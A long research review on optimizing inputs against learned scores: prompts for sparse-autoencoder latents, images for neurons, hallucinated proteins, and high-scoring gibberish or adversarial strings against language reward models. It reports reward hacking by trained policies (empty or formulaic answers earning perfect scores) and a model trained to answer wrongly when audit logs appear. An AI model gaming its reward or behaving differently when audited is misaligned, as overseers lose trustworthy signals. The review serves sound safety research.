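The function φ sets low values to zero. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h while a penalty keeps most latents at zero, so only a few out of, say, 16,384 are active at once. Ideally, each latent then responds to one recognizable thing, such as text about magnets.

*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied EPO to latents of GPT-2 Small and an early Gemma model. Most of the prompts matched the kind of text that activated the latent in a dataset. But for a latent that responds to "quite", some of the highest-scoring prompts were just that word repeated many times.

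The fluency penalty also caused many prompts to begin with fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", because the language model rated these as likely openings. The researchers had to put a standard chat opening in front of every prompt to stop this. A fluency penalty is a score from a learned model, so a search can find strange peaks in the penalty as well as in the target.

### Does the search need a fluency penalty?

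Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty keeps the search from getting stuck on gibberish with a low activation, and whether it makes the final prompts easier to understand.

The first experiment ran GCG on 50 latents from the last three sampled layers of Gemma 2 2B, in a set weighted toward difficult cases. The search was repeated with the penalty weight λ at 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher values led to lower activations across the set, so the penalty hindered the search.

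For the second, the team added ten latents for which a search had exceeded the highest activation in the dataset. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for all 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation of what it detects, the dataset passages that activated it most, and three prompts in random order. One came from plain GCG, one from GCG with λ = 1, and one from the team's own method, ADAPT. A rating of 1 meant no discernible pattern, 3 meant a pattern understandable only with the explanation, and 5 meant an obvious pattern that matched the dataset passages. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

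For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Prompts that exceeded the dataset's highest activation were mostly interpretable, even though the search did not favor fluent text. At lower activations the relationship was less clear. Adding the penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings.

ADAPT's prompts got significantly better ratings than those from either version of GCG. ADAPT starts from several groups of prompts, builds them up from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps generated by the language model. It also phases in a fluency penalty during the later steps, so its success doesn't show that a search can work without one. The evidence against the penalty comes from the comparison between the two versions of GCG.

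This is nearly the opposite of what happened with images, where the highest-scoring results were the least recognizable. One likely reason is that tokens already carry meaning. A search over pixels can raise a score with patterns too fine for people to recognize, but the smallest change to a prompt replaces one token with another. If a latent responds to "magnet", a string that activates it strongly will probably contain something like "magnet", whatever surrounds it.

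The raters also had an easier task than someone looking at an unfamiliar image, because they knew what pattern to look for. A prompt can also be interpretable without being natural. When Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to maximize latents for Marvel films and magnets together, the resulting prompt contained the phrase "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. Both patterns are easy to see, but the rest of the prompt is not a sentence anyone would write.

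Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, got a different result on latents of the same model. They counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. Within this range, EPO reached a higher activation than plain GCG on 92% of the latents. The filter favours EPO, because most of GCG's prompts fell outside the range. Without the filter, EPO's prompts still averaged 3.3 times the highest activation in the dataset, compared with 2.2 times for GCG's.

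Cardoso and colleagues found the reverse, with GCG beating EPO on 63% of 486 latents. They attribute this largely to their version of GCG running six independent searches and keeping the best result, while EPO's prompts quickly became minor variations on one another. Comparing the two methods therefore can't isolate the effect of the penalty. The test in which Cardoso and colleagues changed only λ is better evidence, though it covers 50 mostly difficult latents in one model.

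The ranking of the two methods also depends on the exact target. Graham and colleagues first maximized a latent's highest activation on any single token. When they maximized its average activation over the whole prompt instead, the ranking reversed, and GCG beat EPO on 68% of the latents even within the fluent range.

### Narrow targets and broad ones

A search has more ways to raise a score when the target is an output of the whole model. Graham and colleagues took short stories with one editable sentence and searched for edits that would make a chosen word more likely at the end. In one story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the target word was "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a sentence that mentioned shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition. In another story, EPO added "however" to "He installed new locks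 and an advanced alarm system", and the predicted ending changed from "secure" to "vulnerable".

The fluency penalty did little to prevent such shortcuts. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO and plain GCG each inserted the target word into the editable sentence 8 times. A version of EPO in which another language model periodically rewrote the prompts did this only twice. A sentence can be fluent with "however" or the target word in it, so a prior that measures only fluency doesn't distinguish these edits from the ones the researchers wanted.

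In another experiment, they trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log indicated that someone was auditing it, and then searched for text that would set off the wrong answers. Maximizing the probability of wrong answers, a broad target, never produced anything like the audit logs. They then trained a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activations, to recognize the logs. Maximizing the probe's score, a narrower target, produced text much closer to the real logs, and it set off the wrong answers nearly every time. But training the probe required examples of the logs, which someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

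Latents may be easy targets partly because of how they are trained. A sparsity penalty pushes a latent toward zero wherever its pattern is absent, so a high activation is better evidence that the pattern is there than a high score from an image classifier, which has no output for "neither". Consistent with this, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that a latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, described as responding to the Golden Gate Bridge, fits that description only at very high activations. By a rough reading of the graph, these make up less than 10% of the cases in which the latent is active. The highest activations are then the easiest to interpret, as they were for the "example" neuron.

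The protection is limited because the autoencoder learns from ordinary text, not from strings designed to mislead it. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a single token can often switch a chosen latent on or off.

*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) extends the search to broader traits. It uses gradient ascent with adjustable fluency to find prompts that steer a model away from sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for short-term reward. The prompts significantly reduced sycophancy and the preference for short-term reward. Because the method controls fluency, these results don't show whether a search without a fluency penalty would work for such traits.

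A reward model's score is broader still, because it has to cover every kind of response. Its zero point is only a convention, so training does not push the score of a meaningless string toward zero, as it does with a latent's activation. A rater who knows that a latent detects magnets can check a strange prompt for magnets, but no single pattern marks a good answer. The readable prompts that Cardoso and colleagues found for latents are therefore weak evidence that a reward model's highest-scoring texts will be readable, let alone good.

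## Does an input that maximizes a model's prediction also maximize the real response?

A network's prediction of how a neuron will respond or how a protein will fold is only a proxy, like a reward model's score. Neuroscientists and protein designers search for inputs that maximize these predictions, and they can then measure the real result.

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the procedure used in vision research. Researchers show photographs to an animal, record from its neurons, and train a network to predict the recordings. They then search for the image with the highest predicted response, show it to the animal, and record from the same neurons again.

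There is a general reason to expect the real response to fall short of the prediction f̂(x), which one can write as

f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x)

A search for the input with the highest predicted response favours inputs with a strong real response, but also inputs whose response the model overestimates. Suppose a neuron would fire 10 times a second for each of 1,000 images, and the model's predictions for them range from 7 to 13. The search picks the image with the prediction of 13, which is 3 too high even if the predictions are right on average. How far the real response falls below the prediction depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the real differences between inputs, and on how much the errors grow on inputs unlike the training data.

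### Maximized images for mouse neurons

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed five mice about 5,000 greyscale photographs while recording from more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Overnight, they trained a network on the recordings and generated images that maximized its predictions for 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days, they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same neurons.

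Their search used hand-designed priors to suppress noise. It blurred the image after every step, with less blur as the search went on, and weakened the fine detail in the gradient. It also averaged the gradient over four networks trained from different random weights, so an error specific to one network had a quarter of the influence it would have had if that network were used alone.

The maximized image drew a stronger response than the best striped patch in 131 of the 150 neurons compared, all from one mouse. Neuroscientists had commonly thought that V1 neurons respond best to a simple striped patch. Many of the maximized images instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes.

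The comparison with photographs was closer. For each neuron, the researchers searched 5,000 new photographs for the one with the highest predicted response, after cropping each to the relevant region and matching its contrast. The maximized image produced the stronger response in 114 of 150 neurons, and the difference was statistically significant in 52. Another 11 neurons responded significantly more to the photograph. This comparison may favor the maximized images, because the model also chose the photographs and may have missed the one that would have produced the strongest response.

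The model predicted that the maximized images would draw the stronger response more often than they did. On average, only about two of the 5,000 cropped photographs had a predicted response above three quarters of the maximized image's. In about a quarter of cases, the maximized image drew the weaker response from the real neurons, though noise in the recordings probably explains some of these reversals.

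Walker and colleagues also compared predicted and measured responses to the maximized images and found an average correlation of 0.68. This shows that the predictions were informative, but it doesn't measure how far the responses fell short of them. Predictions of 10, 20 and 30 would correlate perfectly with responses of 5, 10 and 15, even though each response is half the prediction. The sample was also favourable, because the researchers had selected neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well.

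Later work on mouse V1 tested whether a model is also accurate near a peak. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a model to find variants of the maximized image that should keep the response high. As a control, the researchers changed the maximized image in random directions, making each change smaller than in any of the variants. The randomly changed images produced only about 55% of the response to the variants, so the model had correctly identified which changes would keep the response high.

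### Monkey neurons and human brain scans

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo published a similar experiment in 2019 on V4, an intermediate stage of the macaque visual system. Their model predicted the neurons' responses from a single layer of an image network. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) reports that images that maximized the model's predictions drove the real neurons.

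Ren and Bashivan (2024) nevertheless found that models of V4 can lose much of their accuracy on such images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* analyses V4 recordings from three macaques that viewed ordinary objects on photographic backgrounds and abstract patterns produced by an optimization procedure. The models were fitted on some of the object images, then tested on the remaining object images and the patterns. With one standard image network, the correlation between predicted and real responses exceeded 0.6 for 85% of neurons on the object images, but for only 38% on the patterns, where it was below 0.4 for another 40%.

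The review's summary that real responses to synthesized images match the predicted ones is therefore too strong. But a low correlation doesn't show that the patterns failed to excite the neurons. A model may help find patterns that all excite a neuron strongly, yet be unable to rank them.

Ren and Bashivan also fitted a model to the patterns instead of the objects. It predicted responses to other patterns fairly well but could barely predict responses to the objects. The network contained features that could explain either set of responses, but a model fitted to one kind of image didn't generalize to the other. Models built on robust classifiers, which are trained on inputs altered to mislead them, often generalized better, but making the classifiers more robust didn't reliably increase the improvement.

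Shinkle and Lescroart applied the method to people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They used recordings of people watching film clips to predict the response of each small volume of the visual cortex from about 78,000 features of an image classifier. Their search started from noise and used two priors from *Feature Visualization*: random transformations and a search over wave patterns. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used an earlier method, NeuroGen, which searched through a generator instead.

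The maximized images for face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective regions looked like streets and buildings. When two participants viewed images made for five brain regions, four of the regions responded more to their own images than to those made for the other regions. This difference was significant in three regions for one participant and in only one for the other. Images based on four people's data produced the same kind of difference in four new people, and it was significant in three regions. These comparisons show that the images target particular regions, but not that they come close to the strongest possible response, because the alternatives were images made for other regions.

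### Searching on the neuron itself

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced XDream, a method that avoids a predictive model's errors by using a neuron's measured firing rate as the score. The only error in this score is measurement noise.

A neuron provides no gradient, so XDream uses an evolutionary algorithm to search the codes of an image generator, the same one DGN-AM used for artificial networks. In each generation, a monkey sees 40 generated images for a tenth of a second each. The program keeps the codes of the ten images that made the neuron fire most and creates 30 new codes by mixing and altering existing ones. A search runs for up to 250 generations and takes one to three hours.

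Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such searches in six monkeys, on recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Responses to the generated images rose significantly in 45 of them. The strongest responses to generated and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the generated image was stronger in 24 of these. The monkeys saw at most a few thousand natural images, so others may evoke stronger responses. The researchers tested this more thoroughly on the artificial network CaffeNet, where most of XDream's images activated their target unit more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did.

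XDream's images can reportedly excite neurons more than images optimized through network models of neurons. This is direct evidence that an image that maximizes a model's prediction can fall short of the real neuron's maximum response. XDream is also limited, because it can find only images that its generator can produce.

### Face neurons without faces

Face neurons in the inferior temporal cortex fire much more for faces than for other objects. If such a neuron detects faces, the image that excites it most should look like a face. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, tested this with 39 images that XDream had evolved for face neurons. They counted a neuron as a face neuron only if it responded at least about three times as strongly to faces as to other objects.

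The evolved images excited these neurons about as much as faces did, and sometimes more. For the evolved images, one neuron fired on average 64 times a second above its background rate, compared with 26 for human faces. But when people described the images in one word, only 4% of the answers were "face". The most common answer was "monkey", at 14%.

The generator's painterly style doesn't explain this. When the researchers redrew photographs of faces with the same generator, 30% of the answers were "face", and many of the others were words such as "man" or "woman". Still, people rated the evolved images as slightly more face-like than images evolved for other neurons.

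The face neurons fired more for natural images that people rated as more face-like, even when the researchers left out the actual faces. The evolved images produced some of the highest firing rates but received low ratings. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to visual features common in faces rather than to faces as a category.

The neurons in this experiment did fire strongly, so the peaks were real. The description of the neurons as face detectors failed, although it had fitted ordinary images well. A reward model could fail in a similar way if it rewards features that usually accompany good answers, such as a confident tone. Its scores would track quality on ordinary answers, but a search could still find high-scoring answers that have those features without the quality.

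### Proteins that a network is confident about

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Structure predictors are networks that estimate this shape from the amino acid sequence. Designers can also use these networks to design proteins. They start with a random sequence, change one amino acid at a time, and mostly keep the changes that make the prediction more definite. They call this hallucination, by analogy with DeepDream. To test a design, they insert a gene for it into bacteria, then check whether the bacteria produce the protein and whether it folds as predicted.

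Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, used trRosetta, a network that predicts the distance between every pair of amino acids in a chain. For a random sequence, the predicted distances are vague. They searched for sequences that maximized the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted distances from those expected from the chain's length alone. RLHF, by contrast, penalizes Kullback–Leibler divergence.

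The researchers generated 2,000 sequences and tested 129 in the laboratory. Of those tested, 27 (21%) gave well-behaved proteins whose measured mix of helices and sheets agreed with the prediction. The researchers determined three structures in detail, one of them after altering the protein's surface. These structures differed from the predicted shapes by about 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 ångströms on average. For comparison, neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

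The hallucinated proteins had more regular shapes than natural ones, with neat helices and sheets and few long loops. Many also stuck together, because they had water-repelling amino acids on the outside. Anishchenko and colleagues suggest that the network learned this feature from natural proteins, which often have water-repelling patches where they bind to partners. When they replaced some of these amino acids in a few designs, the altered proteins stayed separate.

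Simulations with Rosetta, a program based on the physics of folding that was not used in the search, gave little warning of the failures. For all 129 designs, they found no shape with a lower energy than the designed one, yet 102 designs did not pass the laboratory tests. Rosetta estimates which shape a chain will take, and a protein can fail for other reasons, such as clumping inside the bacteria.

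### Redesign by a second model

In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) tried the same approach with AlphaFold2, a more accurate structure predictor. They wanted proteins made of several identical chains arranged in a ring. Their search maximized AlphaFold2's confidence in the predicted structure and a measure of symmetry, and it usually converged within a few hundred steps.

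Wicky and colleagues tested 150 protein designs with high predicted confidence. The bacteria produced almost no usable protein from them (a median of 9 milligrams per litre of culture). A few designs dissolved slightly, but none of these had both the right size and the right mix of helices and sheets. Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found sequences exploiting the network's errors, and compared the result to the unrealistic images that activation maximization produces from classifiers.

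They then kept the predicted shapes and replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, a network that Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. It takes the path of a protein's backbone through space and generates a sequence likely to fold that way. Its training data were experimentally determined structures, and for natural backbones it recovers about 52% of the original amino acids, compared with 33% for Rosetta.

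The team generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape and used AlphaFold2 only to check them. Of the 96 redesigned proteins they tested, 71 were produced in large amounts, and the median yield rose to 247 milligrams per litre. Fifty were about the right size, and a more precise measurement showed that at least 21 had the intended number of chains. Seven crystal structures matched the predicted shapes closely, with a median deviation of 0.6 ångströms.

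AlphaFold2's peak was therefore partly real, because the search had found shapes that proteins can take but paired them with sequences that didn't work. The two groups of designs were not perfectly matched, since the researchers redesigned only some of the shapes and filtered the new sequences. Still, such a large difference in yield is hard to explain by selection alone.

ProteinMPNN acted as a kind of prior, since it favours sequences like those of known proteins. But the designers applied it after the search, whereas an image prior or a KL penalty restrains the search while it runs. This was possible because a protein's shape and sequence are separable, so they could keep the shape and discard the sequence. A later vaccine project, *Deep learning–enabled scaffolding of spatial arrays of PfCSP epitopes*, also ran its hallucinated designs through ProteinMPNN.

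In this case, a second structure predictor did give a warning. An updated version of RoseTTAFold made low-confidence predictions for most of the original sequences but correctly predicted the shapes of almost all the redesigned ones. Comparing predictors can thus expose errors specific to one network, but not errors they share or properties that neither estimates.

### How much searching a score can bear

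AlphaFold2's confidence is much more useful for choosing among designs made by another method. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a project in which researchers designed proteins to bind to a target, then used AlphaFold to discard the unpromising ones, which raised the share of successful designs 8- to 30-fold. Filtering compares a limited set of candidates, much as best-of-N does, while hallucination makes hundreds of changes in a row, each chosen because it raised the score. Wicky and colleagues make a similar point about their redesigned sequences, which needed only dozens of evaluations, leaving less opportunity to exploit AlphaFold2's errors.

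The harm from missing the true peak also depends on whether success is a matter of degree or can be ruined by one flaw. A neuron's response is graded, so an image can miss the peak and still excite the neuron more than most photographs do. A protein has to dissolve, fold and assemble, and one bad property can ruin it. Answers to prompts can resemble either case, since a slightly wordy summary is still useful but a computer program with one wrong line may be worthless.

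These experiments don't give a success rate that applies to reward models. AlphaFold2 is more accurate than trRosetta on natural proteins, yet the designs found by searching with it did worse in the laboratory. Accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring inputs will work, though the two projects differed too much in their aims and scores to show that accuracy makes peaks worse. The researchers learned how far their predictions fell short only by growing the proteins. For a reward model, the corresponding test is to find the highest-scoring outputs and have people judge them.

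## Which texts do language reward models score highest?

Among single-token answers, reward models mostly score sensible words such as "love" and "freedom" highest. When the answer can run to two thousand tokens and need not be readable, a search can find gibberish that scores far above a good answer. Searches over strings of a few to about a hundred tokens have given mixed results that depend on both the search and the reward model.

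### Every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues took the ten reward models they searched token by token from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Nine ranked in its top twenty. All ten were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3, and they ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their vocabularies include English words, pieces of words, other languages, emoji, blank spaces and scraps of program code, and any of these could have scored highest as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

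In eight of the ten models, the highest-scoring word was a form of "love", usually in capitals. "LIFE" came first in one model and "freedom" in another. The next highest were mostly words like "joy", "happiness" and "opportunity". Grammar mattered little, as one model scored "miraculous" above "miracle". The same model ranked "hope" below "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

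One model was an exception. It scored "LOVE" highest, but the special token that marks the end of a text came second. Its top twenty also included "UNKNOWN" and `InterruptedException`, the name of an error in the programming language Java.

### Where the models disagree

Two of the ten models came from one developer, who had trained them on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama had high scores for "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery", and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of code.

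Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the language models the reward models were built on. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used a word list from psychology that separates agency words, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), from communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The ten highest-scoring answers of the Gemma-based reward models contained on average five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based ones, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The original Gemma and Llama language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training on human comparisons.

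In the same follow-up, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data to see whether comparisons would remove the difference. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma-based and Llama-based models came close together only after about 100,000 comparisons, and a model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Some of these models also scored odd words highest. After about 77,000 comparisons, the Llama-based model's top answer was "groot", Dutch for "big". The Qwen-based model's was "ERCHANTABILITY", a piece of "MERCHANTABILITY", which software licences print in capitals. A reward model's highest-scoring words therefore partly reflect the text its base model learned from, not only what people preferred.

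Christian and colleagues also compared the ten original models with people. On the website EloEverything, about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. When the reward models scored the site's roughly 7,500 items, five of them scored "Unconditional love" highest, but one scored "Sports bra" highest and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". On average, two reward models ranked about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the visitors did so for about 65%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, and the models ranked it about 320th on average. Some disagreement between the models and the visitors is expected, because the visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as names. The disagreement among the models is harder to justify, because developers build them all for the same purpose.

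### Framing and common words

Changing "greatest" to "best" in the question hardly affected the scores. Asking for the "worst" thing raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few scored high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and, again, "sonder".

The models generally made finer distinctions among words that suited the question. When the question asked for the best thing, the score depended more strongly on tone among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, five models showed the opposite pattern. Christian and colleagues point out that labelers are normally asked to pick the better of two responses rather than the worse one. They suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart, which would matter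 if the aim is to avoid harmful ones.

Common words also tended to score higher, partly because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. After the researchers corrected for emotional tone, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A word's frequency has no bearing on whether it is a good answer, so this may be another trace of pretraining.

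### Low scores for groups of people

Some of the lowest scores went to neutral words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model that preferred "freedom", "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of about 128,000 answers to the question about the greatest thing. A search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens found "Jews" for both the greatest-thing and worst-thing questions. EloEverything's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models' average rank for it was about 6,600th.

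Christian and colleagues suggest that these low scores come from training reward models to be harmless. Labelers reject offensive responses, which mention these groups more often than other responses do. A reward model can then reduce its training loss by giving the groups' names themselves low scores. The explanation is plausible, but the models' developers documented their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm it.

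### Adding a few more tokens

To search longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted GCG, which uses gradients to choose which token to swap, and applied it to their smallest model, based on Gemma. For a prompt to name the greatest thing in one word, the search found `** LOVE **`, which scored 9.0, while "LOVE" alone had scored about 4.6. Many chatbots use these asterisks to mark bold type. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 4.4 means that about 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks, which is hard to believe.

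The researchers then dropped the words "in one word" from the question and searched for longer answers. The highest-scoring one (9.7) was `Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!` Another search started from a sensible remark that there is no objectively best thing and ended with a string that still described the matter as "subjective" but finished with "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". Neither answer reads naturally, but they show that the model rewards love, praise, a friendly tone and avoiding a definite answer. High-scoring answers about the worst thing were also noncommittal.

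These longer strings scored hardly more than a three-token answer, `** LIFE.`, which got 9.4. The scores may level off at this point, or the search may have got stuck. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a similar result for Starling 7B, another reward model. The search was for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens and used a faster relative of GCG. After 1,000 steps and eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, the best string scored 2.24, while ordinary text from a Llama model averaged 0.33. A stronger search on a different model did find extreme peaks, so this result does not show that reward models in general lack them.

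### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a policy to find high-scoring text instead of editing a single string, and they used no KL penalty. After the policy answers a prompt, a fixed rule replaces its tokens with others, turning readable text into nonsense, and the reward model scores the result. The policy therefore learns to write whatever scores well after the replacement.

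Their main target was a reward model from Skywork that ranked first on RewardBench 2. They tested two kinds of scrambling on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The resulting gibberish averaged scores of +33.64 and +43.78, while answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged +17.48. With the second kind of scrambling, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story scored 30.63 and the policy's response scored 43.75. The policy's response consisted of programming words such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", repeated many times and mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. On average, the policy scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead would mean that people prefer the gibberish with odds of more than 200 billion to one.

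Zhang and colleagues also scored strings of 2,048 randomly chosen tokens. These averaged −3.42, and none beat GPT-5. High-scoring nonsense must therefore be rare, because a reward model that gave high scores to anything unfamiliar would have scored these strings highly too. Before training, the policy's scrambled responses averaged −18.15, even lower than the random strings, and only 9 of 800 beat GPT-5. The scrambling rule stayed the same throughout training, so the rise of more than 60 points came from the policy learning to find high-scoring nonsense.

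The baseline also shows how a simple safety check could mislead. Random sampling is a poor way to find the rare peaks that an optimizer searches for, so a developer who tested this reward model on random nonsense would see low scores and might wrongly conclude that optimizing against it would not favor nonsense. Ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this problem than the experiment, because its policy starts from readable text and a KL penalty usually discourages it from drifting away.

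For one kind of scrambling, the gibberish gained most of its score in the last 256 tokens. The researchers cut the responses short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces averaged below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, but it was above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

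Training helps explain why the jump comes so late. The policy could write at most 2,048 tokens, and the reward model scored only finished responses, so training never rewarded the policy for making the first 1,792 tokens score well by themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high score depends on length. But cutting a response short also removes its ending, and the high score may depend on something in the last 256 tokens. Attaching those tokens to a much shorter response would help separate the two explanations. Under either one, the score is not a simple sum of contributions from repeated fragments, whereas for the fooling images it roughly was.

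The same approach worked on a second reward model, built on Qwen. On that model, GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12, random tokens −7.94, and the two kinds of gibberish +16.86 and +14.81. The weakness is therefore not limited to one base model. But Skywork made both reward models, so the result doesn't show that the weakness extends to every developer's training methods.

### Scores for each step of a solution

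A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, while an ordinary reward model gives the whole response one score. Developers use process reward models mainly for mathematics, where a solution can go wrong at a particular line. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three process reward models in *Reward Under Attack*. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school contest, and searched for one string that would raise the average score when added to all of them. The scores run from 0 to 1.

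| Process reward model | No added string | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

For the smallest model, a 100-token string was enough to bring flawed solutions close to the maximum score. On eight flawed solutions from the following year's contest, the same string raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings found by such searches typically consisted of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which are common in good proofs but don't make a proof correct.

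The search was also much easier when it didn't have to use real tokens. A single freely adjustable vector, used in place of a token's embedding, raised the small model's score substantially, while the best single token the search found raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289. Restricting the search to real tokens therefore gives some protection, but little of it remained when the search could choose 100 tokens.

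The search was less successful on the two larger models. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the result for the larger Skywork model to its size. But one search on that model ended with a lower score than it started with, which may mean the search was weak. One pair of models is also little evidence about size in general.

The Qwen model checks each step for errors and gives the whole solution the score of its worst step, whereas both Skywork models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed and use the last estimate as the overall score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains the appeal of a worst-step rule: if the step scores are added up instead, a few high-scoring steps can make up for a wrong one. With the worst-step rule, an added string would have to make the model miss every error at once to earn a flawed solution a high score.

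This protection works only if the errors are still in the text. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against the Qwen model's score, the policy reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so even its worst step scores high. The string search couldn't find this peak because it could only add text to flawed solutions, not delete them. *Stop Summation* (2025), which argues for scoring a solution by its worst step, reports similar policies that learned to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

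A policy trained against the small Skywork model failed in a different way. Its scores rose above 0.8 while it solved at most 4% of the problems, and its solutions were elaborate but wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had another language model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, this lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so rewording removed about 43% of the gain. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions and scored them with the larger Skywork model, the average change was only about 0.02. The two tests used different models, but they suggest that a reward model's sensitivity to style can be hard to detect in ordinary solutions and become apparent only when a policy is trained against it.

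### How wide are the peaks?

Tiwari and colleagues also report that the peaks they found are wide, so the score stays high when the string changes slightly. A wide peak would be easier to find by accident. They measured width as the volume under the reward surface around a string. For the small Skywork model, the volume was 1.495 around the optimized 100-token string, 2.2 times the 0.689 around a random one.

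But volume depends on height as well as width. The optimized string's score was about four times the score without any string, so a taller peak of the same width could account for the whole difference in volume. The Qwen model's results make the measure look even less reliable, because its optimized string had the largest volume of all, 1.570, although the search had lowered the score. The small model's score stays fairly high around the optimized string, but the evidence doesn't show that the peak is unusually wide.

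### Why one word is safer than two thousand tokens

The least demanding of these searches, scoring every single token, gave the most sensible answers. It takes one evaluation per token but no training. The string searches ran for about 1,000 steps and needed access to the reward model's weights to compute gradients. The gibberish policy needed only the reward model's scores, but learning from them took a full training run on 10,000 prompts.

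The number of candidates a search compares matters more than the compute it uses, because comparing more candidates can turn up larger errors in the score. As a rough illustration, suppose the error on each candidate were an independent draw from a bell curve. The largest error among N candidates would be about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is about 5 for 128,000 single tokens and about 220 for all possible strings of 2,048 tokens. Real errors are not independent, and no search can examine more than a tiny fraction of those strings, but long strings still leave far more room for a score to be badly wrong.

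Training also covers short answers better. The text used to train base models includes many sentences of praise containing "love", and reward models inherit what the base models learned from it. Reward training then adds comparisons between responses that a language model might write. Two thousand tokens of scrambled code resemble neither kind of text, so training does not correct a high score for them.

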